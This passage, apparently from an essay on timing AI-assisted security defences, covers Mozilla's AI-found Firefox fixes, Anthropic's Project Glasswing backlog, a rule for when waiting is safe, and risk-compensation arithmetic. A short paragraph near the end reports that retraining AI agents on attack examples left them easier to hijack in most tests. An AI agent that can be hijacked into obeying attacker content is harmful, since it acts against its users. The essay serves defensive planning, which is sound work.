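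Mozilla's experience is the closest example to a real defensive project. Mozilla had tried older models such as GPT-4 on its code, but they raised too many false alarms to be practical. In early 2026, it fixed 22 security flaws in Firefox that Opus 4.6 had found (Axios, *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI*, 2026). A later release fixed 271 that Mythos Preview had found. Firefox's monthly security fixes rose from 20 to 30 in 2025 to 423 in April 2026.

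Part of that rise came from Mozilla's own work. Its engineers had built a system around Opus 4.6 that searched the code, tested each suspected flaw, removed duplicates and passed the rest to the people who would fix them. They credit better methods as well as better models, and they found that switching to the new model was trivial once the system existed. A team that had waited for Mythos Preview would have had to build such a system first, while attackers' models kept improving.

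The security researcher Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, disputes that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws, and complains that Anthropic withheld the details needed to check. XBOW's comparison suggests that Mythos is better, but it covers only one older model.

If later models do find more, a team can search now and search again later. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and that a search finds 37 this year and 77 next year, as in the contest. A team that waits leaves all 100 open for a year, while a team that searches twice leaves 63 open and, after the second search, has found at least as many as the team that waited. Searching twice requires one extra search and people's time to check what it turns up.

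That checking can take the most work. In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations early access to Mythos Preview through its Project Glasswing programme, and in the first month they found more than 10,000 severe flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic also searched open-source software, which is often maintained by volunteers. By late May maintainers had repaired only 75 of the 530 severe flaws it had reported to them, and some asked it to slow down. In June it still extended the programme to about 150 more organisations, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

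By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had listed nearly 38,000 possible flaws in open-source software and reported 5,087 of them, and maintainers had repaired 629. Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 repairs in the public record, 15 of them added since September, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Maintainers can fix a flaw without announcing it, which may explain much of the difference, but by either count most of the reported flaws are still open.

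Companies that repair their own code do better. Anthropic reported that customers using its security tool with a publicly available model patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Mozilla needed more than 100 people to write, review and release its fixes. For a campaign on volunteer-run software, a model that finds more flaws would only add to a backlog that is already too long. The campaign would gain more from paying people now to check and repair the flaws it has already found.

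### Where waiting is still the better choice

If protection isn't needed until month D, a team can wait until month D − N and still finish on time, even if AI never improves again. If the threat is expected in month 36, the example team can safely wait 12 months. If AI keeps doubling in speed every six months, the team then works for six months instead of 24 and finishes in month 18.

A team that waits longer than D − N needs further progress to meet its deadline. If it started in month 24, the work would take only 1.5 months at the expected rate of progress, and even with a 12-month doubling time the team would finish in month 30. But if progress stopped, it would finish in month 48, a year too late. The rule is only as reliable as the estimate of D, and in view of Zero Energy a team should use the earliest date it considers plausible.

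Waiting can also be right if an early defence would be weak and people would trust it too much. Suppose a defence stops a fraction g of attacks, and people who rely on it expose themselves to a fraction r more attacks than before. It leaves them safer only if

(1 − g) × (1 + r) < 1, or r < g/(1 − g)

A defence that stops 37% of attacks does more harm than good if it leads people to take more than 1.59 times as much risk as before. For a defence that stops 77%, they would have to take more than four times as much. These are the detection rates from the DARPA contest, used here as an illustration. The case for holding back a weak defence is strongest when it would lead people to drop an older precaution, such as keeping a hospital's equipment off the internet.

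Some early defences fail from the start. Researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH in Stockholm retrained AI agents on a larger collection of attack examples to make them harder to hijack. Help Net Security reports that the agents became easier to hijack in three of the four tests. A team that had released such an agent without testing it would have made its users less safe while telling them they were safer.

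Repairs to known flaws seldom carry this risk, since fixing one flaw in a program doesn't lead users to take down their firewall, but detectors and hardened AI agents do carry it. A team building a detector or a hardened agent can start collecting examples and writing tests at once, run the defence alongside the existing precautions, and remove those precautions only after the defence has withstood attacks by the newest model the team can get.
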